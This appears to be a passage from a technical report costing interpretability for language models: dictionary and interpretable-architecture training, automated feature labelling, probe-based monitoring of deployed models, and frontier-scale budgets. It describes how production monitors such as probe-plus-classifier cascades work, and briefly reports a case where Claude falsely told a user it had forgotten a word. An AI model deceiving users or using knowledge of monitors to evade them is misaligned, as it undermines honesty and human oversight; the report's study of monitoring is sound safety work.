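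The ParityTransformer, introduced in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026), applies a similar idea to larger models. It puts a dictionary-like bottleneck in front of every MLP, so that the MLP receives only a few active features. An ordinary bottleneck stores and fetches a direction for every feature, but here the chip computes each direction from the feature's number, using the parity (odd or even) of selected binary digits. The method guarantees that any two directions are nearly perpendicular. To find the active features, the program scores a first group, then only the "children" of the highest-scoring ones, so it doesn't have to score every feature.

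The 1.3-billion-parameter model needed 20 billion training tokens to match the loss of a dense model trained on 3 billion tokens, or 6.7 times as many. Each token also took longer to process, and Mack and colleagues put the total training cost at 8 to 14 times that of the dense model. The upper figure seems to use a slowdown measured on a smaller model. The 1.3-billion-parameter model took 1.22 times as long per token, which gives a multiple of about eight. Its token ratio was lower than the 9.4 measured at 200 million parameters, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

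The experts in a mixture-of-experts model usually mix unrelated concepts, but two research designs try to make them readable. Monet uses a very large number of tiny experts, and MoE-X trains experts whose neurons are rarely active. A bilinear layer replaces the MLP's usual nonlinear function with a product of two linear ones. Each output is then a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, so researchers can analyse the layer from its weights without running any text through it. The layer may still be hard to interpret, because each output could depend on about 134 million pairs at the reference model's width.

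Concept-based models have the smallest reported penalty at a useful size. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in several masked tokens at a time. Just before the output layer, a concept module splits the activation into three parts:

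```
h = k + u + ε
```

Here *k* is a weighted sum of directions for more than 33,000 concepts with human-readable labels, *u* is a similar sum for concepts the model found without labels, and ε is whatever is left. The output layer is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the three contributions. An engineer can see which concepts raised a token's score and can strengthen or weaken a concept directly.

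Guide Labs used a 0.6-billion-parameter model to help label over a trillion tokens. By the 2*N* rule, this takes only about 2% of Steerling's training compute. Building the concept list took additional work.

The module holds 4% of Steerling's parameters, and Guide Labs expects less than 1% at frontier scale. The share is much larger in tiny models. In *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), a Steerling-style version of a 4.2-million-parameter model has 6.1 million parameters.

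Steerling scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models differ in data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance. A better test compared models trained with and without the module across a thousandfold range of compute. The module shifted the scaling exponents by a small, fixed amount, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that the penalty does not grow with scale. That may be slightly too optimistic. If the exponent links loss to compute, a fixed shift means that the extra compute needed to match a model without the module grows slowly with scale. An exponent 2% smaller would add about 15% to the compute needed for every thousandfold increase in scale.

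### Whether a smaller penalty means a better design

The penalties line up fairly well with how much of the model each design constrains.

| Design | Largest model tested | Penalty at equal loss | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100–1,000 times the compute | connections in the circuit for a task |
| ParityTransformer | 1.3 billion parameters | 8–14 times the training compute | features entering each MLP |
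| Sparse Transformer | five layers, width 256 | 5.7 times the weights per layer | individual MLP neurons |
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters | small shift in scaling | concepts at the final step |

Steerling is cheap mainly because it leaves nearly all of the model unchanged. The layers below the concept module are an ordinary transformer, with nothing added to make them readable. A user can learn that a medical concept raised the score of a word, but not how the model decided that the concept applied. Madsen and colleagues say that their definition does not guarantee an understanding of every neuron or attention head.

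Their measure of how much the concepts explain is also generous. It counts unlabelled concepts along with labelled ones, so a model could score highly even if most of its predictions ran through concepts nobody had named. A labelled concept can also carry hidden information. In their example, a "sports" concept might encode gender. This standard may be enough for a customer who wants to trace or adjust the topics in an answer, but it is much weaker than what a safety team would need to check for hidden reasoning.

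The ParityTransformer shows what better engineering can achieve when the standard stays roughly the same. With an ordinary bottleneck at every MLP, the 1.3-billion-parameter model would have 4.5 billion parameters and take 3.15 times as long per token as a dense model. Its computed directions reduce that slowdown to 1.22 times and add almost no parameters. But the model still needs 6.7 times as many training tokens, which now accounts for most of the extra training time. The need for more tokens seems to come from the constraint itself, so faster software won't remove it.

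The ParityTransformer's features are not clearly easier to read than a dictionary's, either. On a standard test of how well a language model can describe features, they scored 0.80, while features from two kinds of SAE trained on the dense model scored 0.86 and 0.89. On three tasks, though, changing the model's answers took fewer edits with the ParityTransformer's features than with the SAEs'. This fits the main argument for the design, that an MLP can only use information that passes through the listed features. Attention has no such bottleneck, because adding one there made the features worse.

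A lab could instead train an ordinary model and use the compute it saves to train dictionaries. If the interpretable design takes eight times the training compute, the saving is seven pretraining runs. Training a dictionary with 16.8 million features for every layer of the reference model would take about 45% of one run, even without skipping the zeros. The interpretable design's guarantee that the MLPs use the features therefore has to justify about 15 times the compute needed for the full set of dictionaries.

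## Costs that recur after training

A newly trained dictionary is a list of numbered features without names, and most of the work of using it is still to come.

### Labelling the features

People can't label millions of features by hand, so language models do it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a pipeline that later work often copies. It runs the model being studied and its dictionary over ten million tokens and records where each feature activates. For each feature, it then shows a language model 40 32-token snippets with the activating tokens marked and asks for a short description.

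A second call to a language model, the scorer, checks the description against new snippets. In a detection test, the scorer predicts which snippets activate the feature. In a fuzzing test, it receives snippets with some tokens marked and evaluates whether the marks fit the description.

Checking feature descriptions costs far more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues estimate that, with Llama 3.1 70B, writing descriptions costs $200 per million features, a detection test on 100 snippets per feature adds $5,880, and a fuzzing test adds $6,760. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer, the two tests cost about $117,000. The $200 estimate is probably too low, since the snippets alone would cost over $400 at the token price implied by the scoring figures, but correcting it would hardly change the total. A much cheaper test, which compares numerical summaries of the description and the snippets,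 costs about $500 per million features, but its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing.

Newer models have not made describing features and testing the descriptions much cheaper. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to write descriptions and GPT-5 mini to test them, at 2.35 cents per feature. At OpenAI's list prices, about 1 cent of that pays for the description and 1.4 cents for the test. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports a similar cost of roughly $1,000 for what seem to be 60,000 features, or about 1.7 cents each. A quarter of those features failed the quality threshold. The expense was one reason the project stopped there.

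| Work done | Per feature | 1 million features | 16.8 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only, Llama 3.1 70B (Paulo and colleagues) | $0.0002 | $200 | $3,400 |
| Description and two tests, Llama 3.1 70B (Paulo and colleagues) | $0.013 | $12,800 | $215,000 |
| Description and detection test, GPT-5 mini (*Activation Oracles*) | $0.017 | $17,000 | $280,000 |
| Description by GPT-5.2, tests by GPT-5 mini (Chen and colleagues) | $0.0235 | $23,500 | $394,000 |

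At the highest of these rates, labelling and checking the 16.8-million-feature dictionary costs more than training it, which took $110,000 to $330,000.

Quoted prices for labelling features are hard to compare because they depend on the language model and the amount of checking. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes features in a structured language, puts the cost of labelling one GPT-2 dictionary at $65 with GPT-4o mini and $1,088 with GPT-4o. In a July 2024 post, the research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, down from about $200,000 with earlier methods. At the rates in that post, $8,500 covers writing the descriptions and testing each one on about five snippets.

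Larger dictionaries also need more text to supply the snippets. In a 131,000-feature SAE on Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of features never activated in the ten million tokens. If 100 of 16.8 million features are active on each token, ten million tokens give an average of 60 activations per feature. A billion tokens would give 6,000 and cost about $2,700 in chip time on the reference model, so this cost stays small.

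### What a label score is worth

A description can score well without being right. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The software had put an average of 3.6 marks on the wrong snippets and 1.9 on the right ones. A rule that ignored the descriptions and only counted marks, but was given the number on the wrong snippets, reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

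The language models may not have used this cue. When Chen removed it, the one scorer tested did about as well as before, and the study does not show that published rankings of features are wrong. Still, a lab that pays $394,000 for labels and scores should want to know whether the scores depend on the labels. A simple control is to score each feature again with another feature's description. On snippets cut at random positions, one scorer's predictions had an average correlation with the real activations of 0.331 when given the right description and 0.013 when given a wrong one. Running this control on 5,000 features would cost about $70 at the testing price above. That sample is large enough to judge a dictionary as a whole, but not each label in it.

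### Labelling only what a question needs

Chen and colleagues argue for choosing the relevant features before labelling them. A single prompt activated about 4,200 features in a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B. Labelling all of them would cost $98, while labelling only the 100 that most affected the answer would cost $2.35. The same features kept recurring across 2,000 prompts for one task, so the whole set came to about 4,400 features, which would cost $103 to label. Labelling the full dictionary of 524,288 features would cost $12,321.

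The saving makes the analysis less complete. With 100 features per prompt, the reduced circuit kept only about 35% of the model's performance on the task, and 40% on Gemma 2 2B. Cutting to 50 dropped a feature that detected two names joined by "and", which was part of the sentence structure the task relied on. A lab that labels on demand also leaves most of its dictionary unnamed, so it is less likely to find a concept that nobody thought to look for.

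### The analyst's time

Labels describe features one at a time, and people still have to work out how the features combine to produce an answer. The published figures for how long this takes all come from easy cases. Gao and colleagues chose their three weight-sparse circuits because they seemed simple. Each circuit took a researcher-day, which included removing leftover nodes that the automatic pruning had missed and checking each node's description by changing its activation.

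Anthropic estimated in March 2025 that understanding one circuit traced in an ordinary model took a few hours, even on prompts of only tens of words. After automatic pruning, a trace often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels but found human ones more reliable. They also had to group related features by hand, because no automatic method they tried produced all the groupings they needed. They call this step labour-intensive and say it probably loses information.

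If an analyst costs $150 an hour, including overheads, and a trace takes three hours, each trace costs $450. Since only about a quarter of Anthropic's traces were satisfying, a useful one costs about $1,800 if the failures take as long as the successes. The $394,000 for labelling the large dictionary would pay for about 220 useful traces. A lab that wanted thousands of them would spend more on analysts than on anything else described so far, except covering every layer.

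AI agents are an obvious way to reduce recurring costs. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes one agent that searches for features related to a request and another that refines their descriptions. The second agent writes 12 prompts that should activate a feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the model, and revises the description if the results don't match it. For example, it corrected a label about "knowledge and understanding" in technology after finding that the feature responded mainly to informal French.

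A refined description ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are less impressive than they look because the agent made up to four revisions, and if all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. The agent also used the ranking metrics to guide its revisions. But all three models were well behind the frontier by the time the paper appeared in May 2026, so current agents probably do better.

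Marin-Llobet and Ferrando put the cost of refining a feature's label with agents at about 0.6 cents with a cheap model, 34 times the cost of generating a single description, and under 13 cents with frontier models. Refining 16.8 million labels would therefore cost about $100,000 with the cheap model and up to $2.2 million with frontier models. These agents work on individual features, though. An agent that could trace and test whole circuits would save much more, because analysts spend most of their hours on that work.

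### Monitoring a model in use

To monitor a deployed model, a lab only has to run the encoder, since it needs to know which features are active and not what the activation looks like when rebuilt. Encoding takes 2*nd* FLOP per token and running the model takes 2*N*, so:

```
extra compute  =  2nd / 2N  =  nd / N
```

A linear probe takes only 2*d* FLOP. The table gives the results for the reference model, which costs about $1,600 to run over a billion tokens.

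| Monitor | Share of inference compute | Cost per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One linear probe | 0.000004% | under 1 cent |
| 1,000 chosen features | 0.004% | 7 cents |
| 1 million features, one layer | 4% | $70 |
| 131,072 features at every layer | 67% | $1,060 |
| 16.8 million features, one layer | 71% | $1,130 |

These are shares of a dense model's compute. If the reference model used only an eighth of its weights on each token, as a mixture-of-experts model might, the million-feature encoder would add 36% to its compute instead of 4%. Memory use grows too. In 16-bit precision, the encoder for 16.8 million features takes up 550 GB, enough to fill the memory of about seven H100s for every running copy of the model.

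Monitoring a thousand chosen features takes little compute because the lab can discard the rest of the encoder. This works directly with a JumpReLU dictionary. With TopK, the lab would first have to replace the ranking of scores with a fixed threshold for each feature and test the result. In either case, each monitored feature is then a list of *d* weights and a threshold, which makes it a probe, and the large dictionary serves only to find the weights.

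Systems in use mostly rely on probes. In early 2025, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers used separate language models to screen prompts and answers for dangerous content, which added 23.7% to inference compute. Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic described in January 2026, uses probes on the model's own activations and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more compute. Anthropic reported about 1% added compute and a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic.

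If the full classifier in such a cascade has a 24% inference overhead when run on all traffic, running it on only 4% of traffic reduces that to about 1%, and the probe adds almost nothing. The saving depends on how often the probe raises false alarms, because each one triggers the full classifier. If the probe flagged a quarter of all traffic, the overhead would rise to 6%.

Google DeepMind reached a similar design. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that pairing probes with a language-model classifier gave the best accuracy at a low cost, and the work informed the probes Google deployed in Gemini. It also found that a probe's accuracy on its training data was a poor predictor of its accuracy on real traffic, which includes much longer inputs and multi-turn conversations. Most of the cost of a production probe therefore comes from collecting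 and testing data rather than from running the probe.

An exception is Goodfire's work with the Japanese company Rakuten, where the deployed detector uses SAE features to find personal information in users' messages. SAEs take little compute to run on small models. For a model with eight billion parameters and a width of 4,096, encoding 65,536 features at one layer adds about 3% to inference compute.

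### When the model changes

A lab that pretrains a new model from scratch needs a new dictionary, because the same concept will generally have a different direction and the activations may have a different width. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and usually changes them much less, so the old dictionary may still work.

Tests on open models mostly support reusing a base model's sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on its chat version. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that this worked well for Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model, but not for the first Gemma 2B. Lieberum and colleagues found only a small loss when they applied SAEs from the base version of Gemma 2 9B to its instruction-tuned version. However, these tests mainly measure reconstruction. Smith and colleagues' SAE detectors for harmful intent still performed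 worse than ordinary probes after further training on chat data.

Updating the 16.8-million-feature dictionary on a billion tokens from the fine-tuned model would cost about $8,400 with dense training, including the cost of running the model, compared with up to $330,000 for training the original. A sensible rule is to measure the old dictionary's reconstruction error on the new model's real traffic, update the dictionary if the error has grown, and retrain from scratch only if the update fails.

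Unlike retraining, updating also preserves most of the labels, because each feature keeps its number and probably much of its meaning. If retraining changed the large dictionary as much as it changed the SAEs that Delisle and Tan retrained on the same model, at least 32% to 56% of its labels would need replacing, at a cost of $126,000 to $221,000. Retraining on a new model would probably leave fewer matching features.

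A trained explainer could reduce that bill. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserts a feature's decoder direction into a language model and fine-tunes the model's later layers to describe it in words. The explainer needs no example snippets, works on dictionaries it was not trained on, and extends to other models through a small adapter. If an explainer the size of the reference model processed 100 tokens per feature, a million descriptions would cost about $160 in chip time. The lab would still have to test the descriptions, which costs more. The evidence on quality is mixed. The explainer in *Activation Oracles*, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, got better at describing features with this kind of training but did not beat the ordinary method using GPT-5 mini.

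### A one-time cost or a probe for each question

Anthropic's researchers have argued that these costs are lower than they appear, because a lab pays for a dictionary once and can then use it for many analyses. Templeton and colleagues say that finding the features for a new application is fast and cheap, typically taking only one or a few well-chosen prompts, whereas a probe may need a new dataset for each concept. Ameisen and colleagues similarly argue that the cost of training a cross-layer transcoder is spread over all the circuits researchers later trace with it.

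Training and labelling the large dictionary costs about $500,000 to $720,000. Suppose a probe costs $2,500, mostly for two days of an engineer's time to build a dataset, and finding a suitable feature costs $100. The lab then recovers the cost of the dictionary after about 210 to 300 questions, or after about 50 to 140 if it labels features only as it needs them. A large safety team could plausibly have that many questions, but they would all have to concern the same layer of the same model.

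The comparison is less favourable to the dictionary when finding a feature takes longer than the $100 figure implies. When Templeton and colleagues traced a question about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten that most affected the answer, so they had to estimate each feature's effect to find the ones that mattered. More importantly, a lab that wants to rely on a feature as a detector has to measure how often it is wrong. That takes labelled examples, which the lab could have used to train a probe instead. The dictionary therefore saves the cost of a dataset only for questions where a rough answer is good enough.

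A dictionary's cost is shared among all the questions asked about one model, but much of it must be paid again for the next model. A probe's main cost is its dataset, which serves only one question but can be reused for every later model. Retraining a probe on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each would cost about $8 in chip time on the reference model, plus the work of testing it again. Probes should therefore be much cheaper than dictionaries for a lab with a fixed list of risks and several releases a year, and in research tests they have usually been at least as accurate.

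Templeton and colleagues tested the two approaches on equal data by building probes from the same few examples they had used to find features. They computed each probe by subtracting the activations on negative examples from those on positive ones. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions, and in most cases could not use them to steer the model, even where the features worked. But they say this applies only when examples are very scarce, and that it remains to be seen whether the features' advantage matters in practice. A lab rarely has so few examples if it can have a language model write thousands for a few dollars.

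The stronger argument for the dictionary is that it can reveal features nobody thought to look for. In one test, Claude falsely told a user that it had forgotten a word. Templeton and colleagues examined the features active just before the answer and found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. Strengthening it made Claude answer that it could not forget. They would not have known to build a probe for that concept. The break-even calculation does not apply to this kind of search because there is no cheaper probe to compare with. A lab has to decide how much an unexpected finding is worth for each model it releases.

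## Projecting the bill to a frontier model

The largest unknown in a frontier budget is coverage, because nobody knows how many features a frontier model has. Once a lab has decided how many features to look for and in how many layers, the compute follows from simple formulas. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 and weren't sure that a total was the right thing to ask for. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. They judged that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model, which would be untenable without far more efficient algorithms. OpenAI's suggestion of billions or trillions of features came about two weeks later.

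### How rare a concept a dictionary can hold

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in the 34-million-feature SAE. To search for a concept, they gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude then described those features, and a person judged whether any description was specifically about the concept.

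They repeated the search for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each concept, they also counted how often its name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. Common concepts nearly always had a feature and rare ones usually didn't. In all three SAEs, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own feature was slightly below this value:

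```
threshold frequency  ≈  1 / (number of live features)
```

The largest SAE had about 12 million live features, so its threshold was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features.

One plausible explanation for the pattern comes from the simplest model that Michaud and colleagues analyse, in which each concept takes one feature and the best use of *N* features is to cover the *N* most common concepts. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) similarly concludes that dictionaries too small to hold everything recover more of the model's basic concepts as they grow, starting with the most common. It also treats the true number of concepts as unknown and probably very large.

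The rule makes OpenAI's range easier to judge. The reference model trains on 15 trillion tokens, so a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens appears about 15,000 times in its training data, and the model could easily learn something about a subject from that much text. A concept that occurs once in a trillion tokens appears only 15 times. A dictionary with 16.8 million features, 7% of them dead, has a threshold of about one in 16 million tokens, so it would have an even chance of containing a concept that appeared nearly a million times in the training data.

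Even when a concept has no feature of its own, other features may together represent it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. But a safety team searching the list of features for New York City would not find it.

Some extra features also go to finer versions of existing concepts rather than to new ones. One San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE became two in the next and eleven in the largest, each more specific. The two larger SAEs did add a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest. Michaud and colleagues modelled how such splitting could use up an SAE's features. When they looked for signs of this in Gemma Scope SAEs, they found that few features pointed in almost the same direction as another, so the problem may be mild at small sizes.

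More hopefully, what matters may be how often a concept appears in the SAE's training data, which a lab can choose. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether this was so, because they trained their SAEs on text very similar to the model's own training data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a broad review of the field, cites some evidence that the SAE's data matters. SAEs trained on ordinary text generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats had them.

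Suppose a concept appears once in a billion tokens of ordinary text but once in a million tokens of virology papers. A dictionary with a million features, trained only on such papers, might then include a feature for it. That dictionary would cost about $13,000 in chip time for one layer of the reference model, mostly for running the model. The lab would have to choose the right subject but wouldn't need to know the concept in advance.

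It makes more sense for a lab to choose the rarest concept it wants to find, and work out the dictionary size from that, than to budget for "all the features." Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own feature, but would explain nothing.

### Estimates for the reference model

The table below gives this report's own estimates for the reference model, whose pretraining takes 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and costs $72 million. The dictionary rows assume dense training.

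| Scenario | FLOP | Compared with pretraining | Chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes for 100 chosen properties | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 0.001% | $800 |
| 16.8 million features, one layer | 1.3 × 10²³ | 0.4% | $270,000 |
| 16.8 million features, all 120 layers | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 45% | $32 million |
| 1 billion features, one layer | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 times | $230 million |
| 1 billion features, all 120 layers | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 390 times | $28 billion |
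| Weight-sparse model of equal ability | 3.5 × 10²⁷ to 3.5 × 10²⁸ | 100 to 1,000 times | $7 billion to $72 billion |

Each probe again uses 10,000 examples of 500 tokens, which take 3.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to run through the model. At the $2,500 per probe assumed earlier, 100 probes would cost about $250,000, nearly all of it for building datasets.

The rows for 16.8 million features use the 40-billion-token training run worked out earlier. A billion features is 60 times as many. If the number of tokens grows as *n*^0.65, it rises by a factor of about 14, to 570 billion. The compute then rises by a factor of 60 × 14, or about 850, which takes it from 0.38% of pretraining compute to 3.2 times pretraining compute. Covering 120 layers multiplies this by 120.

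The weight-sparse row applies OpenAI's multiple to the reference model's pretraining. The cost of the billion-feature dictionary for every layer falls within the resulting range, but a lab pays for the dictionary once per model, while the weight-sparse multiple would apply again to every token the lab served.

The dictionary rows leave out several costs. Running the model to produce activations adds 0.09% of pretraining compute for the smaller dictionaries and 1.3% for the larger ones, regardless of how many layers the lab covers. A billion-feature dictionary for one layer would need about 6,600 H100s just to hold its weights and optimiser state. Labelling and checking its features at 2.35 cents each would cost $23.5 million, or $2.8 billion for all 120 layers.

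A trillion features, the top of OpenAI's range, is far out of reach with these methods. By the same arithmetic, training that many features for one layer would take about 290,000 times the pretraining compute. It would also take 51 trillion training tokens, more than three times as many as the reference model trained on.

The table supports Anthropic's judgement, even without the extreme rows. Training a dictionary for every layer takes as much compute as pretraining once each dictionary has about 27 million features with dense training, or about 80 million if the software skips all the zeros. Those dictionaries would be only about two to five times the size of the SAE that OpenAI trained on GPT-4 in 2024.

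A budget of ten percent of pretraining compute, or $7.2 million, would buy about 120 million features at one layer or about 6.7 million at each of the 120 layers. If nearly all the features were live, the single large dictionary would have an even chance of holding a concept that appeared about 120,000 times in training. Each of the smaller dictionaries would have the same chance for a concept that appeared over 2 million times. A team looking for rare concepts should therefore concentrate on one layer or a few, while a team that wants to trace computations across layers has to accept a coarser list of concepts.

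### Changing one input at a time

The next table recalculates the two rows that cover every layer, changing one assumption at a time. Each figure is the dictionaries' training compute relative to the model's pretraining compute.

| Change | 16.8 million features per layer | 1 billion features per layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 390 times |
| Software skips all the zeros | 8% | 65 times |
| Model uses an eighth of its weights per token | 3.6 times | 3,100 times |
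| Twice as many pretraining tokens | 23% | 190 times |
| Four dictionaries per layer | 1.8 times | 1,500 times |
| Training to convergence | 0.9 to 3.3 times | 730 to 2,800 times |
| Tokens grow in proportion to features | 45% | 1,600 times |

The share in the mixture-of-experts row looks alarming because pretraining the model costs only $9 million, while the dictionaries for 16.8 million features still cost $32 million. A lab would probably spend the savings on a larger model or more training, so the real ratio should be less extreme. If the dictionaries don't need more training text, doubling the pretraining tokens halves the share and leaves the dictionaries' dollar cost unchanged. The same interpretability project can therefore look cheap or expensive when quoted only as a percentage, depending on how the lab trained its model.

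The table's four dictionaries per layer match the three SAEs and one transcoder that McDougall and colleagues trained for each layer of the Gemma 3 models. They also trained several versions of each, which the table leaves out. Similar repeats helped raise the compute used for the first Gemma Scope to Google DeepMind's figure of 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute.

The convergence row replaces the 40 billion tokens behind both columns with the earlier guess of 75 to 290 billion.

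The token exponent is the least reliable input at a billion features. It has to stop holding at some dictionary size, and each feature there already gets only about a quarter as many examples as in the smaller dictionary. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a feature, the data should grow in proportion to the number of features. That would raise the cost of learning a billion features at every layer to about 1,600 times the cost of pretraining.

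Recent evidence also suggests that 570 billion tokens is too few. Koriagin and colleagues found a rule of about 1,200 different activations per feature, which would require 1.2 trillion activations for a billion features. Training on that many would take 6.8 times the pretraining compute for one layer instead of 3.2.

Replaying a smaller set of activations probably wouldn't help. In their fitted formula, each doubling of the dictionary cuts the number of useful replays by about 31%, so going from 128,000 features to a billion would cut it by a factor of about 110. An extrapolation of more than 7,000-fold isn't reliable in detail, but both results suggest that the 390-times figure is too low for dense training.

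Multiplying one layer's cost by 120 is another simplification. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) used 844 of Google's SAEs to fit a separate scaling law to each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They found that the benefit of a wider dictionary differs between layers, and that depth alone doesn't explain the differences well. The number of independent directions in which activations vary locally and the curvature of the surface they lie on both helped predict the benefit.

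These properties are correlated in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial datasets where they could vary each property separately. More local directions slowed the improvement from adding features, while more curvature left a larger error at the greatest width they tried. This larger error resembles a floor that a wider dictionary may never remove. In the Gemma models, most layers had only two dictionary sizes in common, which is too few to estimate a floor.

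Small differences in the exponent change the budget a lot. For illustration, if the error falls as *n*^−0.2, halving it takes 32 times as many features, but if it falls as *n*^−0.1, halving it takes 1,024 times as many. A lab that wants equal quality at every layer should run small trials at several depths and expect the cost to vary widely between layers. It may do better to accept the error at some layers.

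No combination of the savings tested so far makes the largest dictionary scenario affordable. Skipping all the zeros and routing each activation to one of eight experts would together cut the dictionary's arithmetic by a factor of 48, if the routed dictionary needed no extra features. A billion features at every layer would still take about eight times the pretraining compute, or $580 million. Templeton and colleagues hoped that the model's gradients, which indicate how each activation affects the output, would help an SAE learn rare features from less data.

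### Whether the relative cost rises with model size

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* leaves open whether the relative cost of dictionaries grows more slowly or faster than linearly as models get larger. It adds that the actual cost is unclear because nobody has publicly applied the method to every space of activations in a model. Gemma Scope 2, which came out later that year, comes closer to full coverage, but it has no dictionaries for the queries and keys that determine which earlier tokens attention draws on.

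The answer depends on how fast the required number of features grows. The share of pretraining for all layers is (*n*/6*d*) × (*T*/*D*). Suppose that a lab makes its models wider and deeper in the same proportion, so that *d* grows as *N*^(1/3), and that it increases the pretraining tokens *D* in proportion to the parameters *N*. If the dictionary's tokens *T* grow as *n*^0.65, then:

```
share of pretraining  ∝  n^1.65 / N^(4/3)
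```

The share stays constant if the number of features per layer grows as *N*^0.81. It falls with scale if the number of features grows more slowly than that, and rises if it grows faster. The table shows what happens when the model becomes ten times as large.

| Features per layer | Growth in features | Change in share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | none | falls by a factor of 22 |
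| Fixed multiple of the model's width | 2.2 times | falls by a factor of 6 |
| Break-even | 6.4 times | none |
| In proportion to pretraining tokens | 10 times | doubles |

Google's practice is close to the first row. McDougall and colleagues used the same two widths at every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3. With this approach, the relative cost falls quickly as models grow, but only because the lab accepts a less complete dictionary for the larger model.

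The last row follows from the rarity rule. Suppose a lab wants to find any concept that appears at least 15,000 times in its model's pretraining text. If that text grows tenfold, a concept can be ten times as rare and still appear 15,000 times, so the dictionary needs ten times as many features. The relative cost then doubles, or rises by a factor of 4.6 if the dictionary's training tokens have to grow in proportion to its features.

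A lab could instead aim for the same reconstruction quality on each new model. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need more features to do this, but did not state how fast the number of features grows.

The results from Koriagin and colleagues allow a crude estimate of how the number of features must grow with model size. With 32,000 features, explained variance was 5.3 percentage points lower on Qwen3-8B than on Qwen3-1.7B. On Llama 3.1 8B, each doubling of the dictionary added 2 to 3 points. If the same held for Qwen, the larger model would need 3.4 to 6.3 times as many features to match the smaller one, with 4.7 times the parameters. The number of features would then have to grow as between *N*^0.8 and *N*^1.2, which is at or above break-even. This estimate compares only two models and uses a slope measured on a third, so it is at most a hint that the relative cost rises.

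Ameisen and colleagues also estimated a rising share for cross-layer transcoders, from 1.2% of pretraining compute for Gemma 2 2B to 1.6% for Gemma 2 9B, but they did not try to equalise quality.

The break-even point also depends on how labs make their models larger. If a lab adds parameters but keeps the pretraining text the same, the cost of pretraining grows less, and the relative cost of dictionaries rises once features per layer grow faster than *N*^0.2. If the lab also adds text with each larger model and always spends the same percentage on dictionaries, it loses coverage slowly. In a model ten times as large, the rarest concepts it could expect to find would have appeared in pretraining about 1.6 times as often as the rarest it could find in the smaller model.

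## Whether a lab in competition will pay

A dictionary for one layer of a frontier model is cheap for a large lab, but a competing lab also has to consider the delay. Chips training dictionaries can't train the next model, so the lab reaches each level of ability a little later.

### From lost compute to lost time

Effective training compute is the compute in a training run, adjusted for better algorithms that let a lab do more with each FLOP. Suppose it grows by a factor of *g* each year and a lab gives up a fraction *f* of it. The lab then has to wait until growth makes up the loss:

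```
(1 − f) × g^t = 1
t = −ln(1 − f) / ln(g)   years
```

At *g* = 10, a lab that gives up 10% of its compute falls about 17 days behind, and one that gives up 90% (*f* = 0.9) falls a year behind. The lag doesn't grow as long as *f* stays the same, because the lab's compute still grows as fast as everyone else's.

Tenfold growth is an assumption. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a collection of short findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That counts only hardware, so the true *g* should be higher, and it would reach ten if better algorithms added another factor of four. The right-hand column below therefore shows close to the longest delay a lab should expect. The dictionary rows assume that the lab frees the compute it needs by shrinking its training run.

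| What the lab gives up | Delay at *g* = 10 | Delay at *g* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 16.8 million features at one layer (0.4% on top of pretraining) | under a day | 1.5 days |
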